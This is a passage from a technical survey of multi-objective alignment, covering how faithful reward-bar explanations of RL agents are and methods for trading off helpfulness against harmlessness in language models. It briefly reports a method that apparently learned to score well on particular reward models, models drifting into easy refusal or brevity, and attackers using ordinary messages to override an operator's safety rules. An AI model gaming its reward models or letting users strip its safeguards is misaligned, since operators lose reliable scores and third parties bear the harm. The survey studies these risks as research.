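Other recent studies also measure performance separately from opinion. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and measured how well they identified the causes of an agent's failures, as well as their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies explanations that help people teach a robot their priorities, such as keeping a mug upright and staying away from a laptop. It measures both how well the robot learns those priorities and how easy people find the questions. No user studies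 have yet tested the tools of Osika, Mone and their colleagues, so nobody knows whether grouping policies or flagging unusual pairs leads to better choices.

### Whether an explanation is faithful

When an agent always takes the action with the highest weighted total, the reward bars show the numbers it acts on, but those numbers can still be inaccurate predictions of what will happen. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the bars showed heavy predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts even when the agent attacked an enemy, although the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice. The learning method had estimated the results of the agent's behaviour during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

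Septon and colleagues trained a separate forecast for each type of reward, the approach that misled the agent next to the treasure chest. Their agents acted on the sum of those forecasts, so the bars showed people the real basis for each choice. But each bar described a different future, and the agent could not bring about all of them. A participant could therefore correctly identify an agent's priorities from bars that misrepresented what it would achieve.

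Forecasts are less closely tied to actions when one network forecasts values and another chooses actions, as in the agents that MacGlashan and colleagues studied. The forecasts guide the second network's training but don't select its actions afterwards. If that network has learned to slow down at every doorway, the bars may show a good reason for slowing down that has nothing to do with the doorway. A designer can at least check whether the chosen action has the highest forecast total, and warn the user when it doesn't.

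Explanations of whole policies have a similar weakness. In Sukkerd and colleagues' template, the robot says it "decided not to" follow the alternative, but the planner computes that alternative only after choosing a plan. The comparison is still valid if the totals are accurate, so a designer should take them from fresh test runs rather than the learner's estimates. Rajapakse and colleagues examine a smaller copy trained to imitate the original agent. With equal weights, the copy of the running robot had a speed score about 10% below the original's, so a habit that is important in the copy may be less important in the original.

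None of these methods shows which part of a camera image produced a high incident forecast, such as a person in the corridor or a shadow on the floor. Anderson and colleagues addressed this with maps made by changing the input, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each bar moved. A designer can test the delivery robot the same way by removing the people from a simulated corridor. If the incident forecast stays high and the robot still drives slowly, the robot was reacting to something other than the people.

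## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language models

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless, like the parked delivery robot. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer does what the user asked but is less safe than a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had people compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The raters agreed with each other in 69% of comparisons on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but in only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

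A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. Developers train it, usually starting from a language model, to give each answer a number such that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1/(1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns from their comparisons to score new ones. Another AI model can make the comparisons instead. A lead of two points means an answer has an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the language fluent. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each answer gets a vector of two rewards.

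### Reward vectors without value vectors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward vector arrives only when the answer is complete. At each token, a value vector would predict how helpful and how harmful the finished answer will be.

Many methods score only finished answers, so they don't forecast how a half-written answer will turn out. Others learn to make this forecast during training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, estimate separately for each objective how much better an answer is turning out than expected, then combine the estimates using the weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Dai and colleagues' method to models that also take images, makes separate estimates for reward and cost. But the finished model normally runs without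 these estimates, so an operator can't see the expected harm of a half-written answer.

The main methods differ in what an operator can change later and what that costs:

| Method | What the operator stores | What can change without retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at several weightings | one model per weighting | the choice among trained weightings | one training run per weighting |
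| Averaging parameters | one model per objective | the weights | one run per objective |
| Putting the weights in the prompt | one model | the weights | one run that covers all weightings |
| Limiting harm during training | one model | nothing | separate harm labels and one run per limit |
| Choosing among finished answers | one model and two scoring models | the limit on average harm | several answers per request |
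| Combining predictions | one model per objective | the weights | every model runs for every token |
| Following written rules | one model | the rules | many specially made training examples |

### Training at several weightings

The most direct method is to train a language model on a weighted sum of the reward models' scores, then repeat the training with other weights. Lee and colleagues did this for 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. The training took 102 hours on one A100 GPU.

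Direct preference optimisation is cheaper because it trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, can train on helpfulness comparisons and correct each one with a harmlessness score:

loss = −ln σ((βD − w₂H)/w₁)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. H is the harmlessness score of the answer that people found more helpful, minus that of the other answer. D measures how much more strongly the new model favours the more helpful answer than the original model did, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. With enough accurate data, training leads to

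βD = w₁ × (difference in helpfulness) + w₂ × (difference in harmlessness)

Suppose one answer scores three points higher on helpfulness and two points lower on harmlessness than another. With equal weights, the weighted difference βD is 0.5, so the model shifts towards the more helpful answer. With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, βD is −0.5, and the model shifts towards the safer answer, even though the training data mark the more helpful one as preferred.

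In safety training, MODPO needed 4.0 processor hours per model, against 13.8 for reinforcement learning. Its trade-offs were at least as good overall, though reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can easily discover refusal by trial and error. They used automatic evaluators rather than people to judge the models.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) align language models without reward models. They point out that training on a weighted sum of losses can miss changes that would improve every objective, the same problem that CoMOGA addresses for robots. Their method achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

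### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a language model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters:

parameters = w₁ × (parameters of the helpful copy) + w₂ × (parameters of the harmless copy)

The operator can choose new weights at any time, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy. The method relies on the hypotheses that the averaged model scores at least as high on each objective as the weighted average of the copies' scores, and that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. Both are plausible only if the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it.

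The first hypothesis is a weak claim, since picking one of the copies at random for each request would produce the same average scores. But random choice would send some dangerous requests to the copy trained only to be helpful, whereas averaging the copies gives everyone the same compromise.

Rame and colleagues tested the second hypothesis on summaries, trading completeness against factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower score is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and training at several weightings scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and training at several weightings scored 1.186. Their chatbot tests did not trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

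Later tests support the objection that averaging models' parameters misses good trade-offs. MODPO consistently beat averages of models trained by direct preference optimisation, and Lee and colleagues also found better trade-offs than parameter averaging did. Averaging might do better if the copies were better chosen. Bone Soups, a later variant, trains each copy on a mixture of objectives, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to match. It did about as well as Lee and colleagues' method at balancing humour against helpfulness, but its results depended on the mixture.

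Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for two to four objectives, and suggest parameter averaging as one way to handle more.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a preference-conditioned network that takes the objective weights as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, also advised checking local laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

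The designers have to decide which weights the model practises on. Practising mostly on nearly equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness the range of trade-offs collapsed. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the practice weights during training, with the goal

maximise over models: the lowest E[**w** · **J**] over the allowed distributions of weights **w**

**J** is the model's vector of average scores. After each round, the algorithm makes the model train more often on weights with low scores. It also limits how concentrated the distribution of weights can become, so that training doesn't jump from one extreme to another. A low score can mean that an objective is hard to satisfy rather than that the model has room to improve, so the extra training may sometimes be wasted.

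MAESTRO took 9 processor hours on the harmlessness and helpfulness task, compared with 19 for parameter averaging and 102 for the 11 separate models. It had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives for which Lee and colleagues report repeated runs. When they trained it on one pair and changed only the prompt to describe another, its answers spanned four to five times the range that the same prompts produced in the original model. The experiments used the 2023 model, so larger current models might need less of this training.

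*Beyond Compromise* (2026) also reports gradual control, with answers becoming steadily more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.9. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that most methods only move along a fixed front. Its method rewrites training questions so that good answers need several qualities at once, and raised the average overall reward by 4.6%.

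### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value estimates at all. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their total rewards:

advantage = (total reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. With this approach, if one answer earns nothing, the other has an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. The GDPO method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then rescales the totals across all prompts in the batch to keep training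 stable.

A made-up group of 16 answers shows why this could matter for safety. The last two columns give the advantages before the final rescaling.

| Type of answer | Number | Rewards added first | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Harmless but unhelpful | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Helpful but harmful | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

When the rewards are added before normalisation, the harmful answer counts as no worse than an unhelpful one. Separate normalisation discourages the harmful answer much more strongly because harm is rare in this group. But if half the answers were only helpful and the other half only harmless, the two normalised rewards would cancel exactly, and GDPO would provide no more learning signal than GRPO.

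Liu and colleagues tested tool use, mathematics and programming, but not harmlessness. On tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. In mathematics, they gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME, a difficult school competition.

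| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate, because it learned to be brief much more easily than to be correct. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers were too long. Liu and colleagues recommend rewarding the easier objective only when the harder one is met, a change that improved accuracy here.

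Following that advice could make a language model less safe. Harmlessness is often the easier objective, because a model can achieve it by refusing. If the model were rewarded for harmlessness only when it was also helpful, it would get no reward for refusing to explain how to make a bomb. For dangerous requests, a designer should instead reward helpfulness only when the answer is harmless.

Other researchers have adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information as it reasons.

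### Limiting average harm during training

Dai and colleagues treat harmlessness as a constraint. Their cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, based on labels covering 14 kinds of harm. Ideally, every answer would score below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average cost instead. They do this with the same kind of adjustable multiplier as in the robot's constrained problem.

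When only the average cost is controlled, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that this kind of control can miss rare but severe failures.

In 2023, researchers put Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, through three rounds of training that cut its share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also found the final version more helpful than the original. After the first round, the researchers added successful attacks to the training prompts, so the multiplier alone doesn't explain the improvement.

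Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, and all of them gave worse trade-offs than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should work just as well, so the gain probably came from adjusting the weight during training or from reaching a good value that lay between two of the seven. Without the multiplier, developers have to find a good weight by hand, as Dai and colleagues say Meta's developers did for Llama 2.

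### Setting the limit after training

Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. For each request, the model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm. A made-up example shows the effect of λ:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
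| Cautious answer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |

To find the value of λ that matches a chosen limit on average harm, LARA uses a small set of prompts:

1. The original model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the algorithm weights each answer by exp((helpfulness − λ × harm)/β) and calculates the weighted average harm. The constant β controls how far the choice of answers may depart from the original model's habits.
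3. If the average exceeds the limit, the algorithm tries a higher λ, and otherwise a lower one.

Average harm never increases as λ rises, so the algorithm can halve the range of possible values of λ at each step. An operator who changes the limit repeats the search without retraining anything. The result is reliable only if real requests resemble the prompts in the set. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on resampled prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of λ.

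For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave 0.6. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, the chosen answers were about as harmless as those of SafeDPO, a preference-training method with a safety term, and more helpful. Dai and colleagues' method still gave the best trade-off, so retraining had an advantage for an operator who rarely changes the limit.

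### Steering each token

A system can also apply the scores while the model is writing, by raising or lowering the probability of each possible next token. This requires scoring unfinished text. Of the three methods Chittepu and colleagues tested, CD-Q did best. It learns a long-run value estimate, predicting the final score from the text so far. A method that applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers did poorly because that model was trained only on complete ones. Dedicated reward models gave answers from all three methods lower helpfulness scores than the original model's answers. The value of λ is only a rule of thumb here, because the theory behind it applies to complete answers.

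Another approach, multi-objective decoding, runs one model per objective and combines their predictions. Lee and colleagues describe it as averaging the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. If the helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the harmless model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the combined probabilities with equal weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, they become 0.42 and 0.58. The models must share a vocabulary, and with five objectives the system must run five models for every token.

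### Following written safety rules

A single harmlessness score doesn't suit every use. A game studio may need violent scenes, while a publisher in the Arab world may want stories without alcohol. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues trained models to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. One set of rules allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. An operator puts the rules in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

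The training data pair each request with several sets of rules, some that allow it and some that don't. An AI judge gives each answer a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for not answering, and a small one for risky content that the rules allow. The model learns to prefer answers with lower penalties. Training therefore fixes the trade-off between refusing and breaking a rule, and the operator controls only the rules.

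The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison model received the same rules and five example answers but no special training. The unfamiliar rules were about weapons, drugs and sexual content, which were not in the training rules.

| Model | Rules | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and examples only | familiar | 28.6% | 1.8% |
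| Trained to follow rules | familiar | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Rules and examples only | unfamiliar | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained to follow rules | unfamiliar | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' main score adds an answer's helpfulness if the answer follows the rules, subtracts it if the answer breaks them, and counts refusals as zero. On familiar rules, the trained model scored 0.408 against the untrained model's 0.217, although it broke the rules almost three times as often. An operator who considers one violation worse than about seven good answers should prefer the untrained model. For unfamiliar rules, the break-even point is between four and five good answers.

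OpenAI's rule-based rewards also use written rules to balance helpfulness and safety. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules are applied during training, so an operator can't change them without retraining the model.

### When the reward models are wrong

All methods that rely on reward models are affected by those models' errors. In Dai and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the combined reward model matched people's helpfulness rankings 74% of the time, and the cost model matched their harmlessness rankings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the raters.

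Training can make reward models' errors worse by favouring the answers they overrate. Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring existing answers with reward models that had not been used to train any of the methods. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but scores fell sharply for Rewards-in-Context, which writes target rewards into the prompt. That method had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models.

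Separate scores make some errors easier to find, but only if they measure different things. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the data for many of these experiments, found no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and safety labels. When Chittepu and colleagues asked the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two dedicated models. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, changing λ made little difference to the chosen answers, so a developer relying on those ratings might have concluded that the safety setting did nothing.

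Chittepu and colleagues recommend using the dedicated models to measure the trade-off. But a low correlation doesn't show that either score is accurate, so developers also need people to check a sample of answers, including answers to new attacks.

### Who may lower the safety setting

A user who can ask a model to be 80% harmless can also ask for 0%. The resulting harm may fall on someone who had no say in the setting, such as the target of a bomb or a harassment campaign. A user's preferences are therefore a weak reason to lower a general harmlessness weight, though they may justify allowing violence in that user's fiction.

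Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may submit rules. The model's provider reviews the rules, changes them if necessary, and gives the company access to a model with the approved rules built in. End users never get direct access to the adjustable model. This makes the provider responsible for judging each request, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that societies disagree about what is safe and whose values should prevail.

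An attacker might still use an ordinary message to override the approved rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining their method with training that teaches a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's. Their model's average score on four standard safety tests went from 98.69 to 98.72 out of 100, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a determined attacker rewriting the rules. To block harms that no customer should be able to permit, a provider can add a separate filter that the system prompt doesn't control.

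Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the people affected could choose among trained policies by consultation or a vote, but warn that this takes time and that every voting system has known flaws. Another option is to give each group its own utility function and put the most weight on whichever group does worst, though someone must still decide which groups to include. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a policy that two groups score at 9 and 1 gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4, while one that both score at 4 gets 4 and is chosen.
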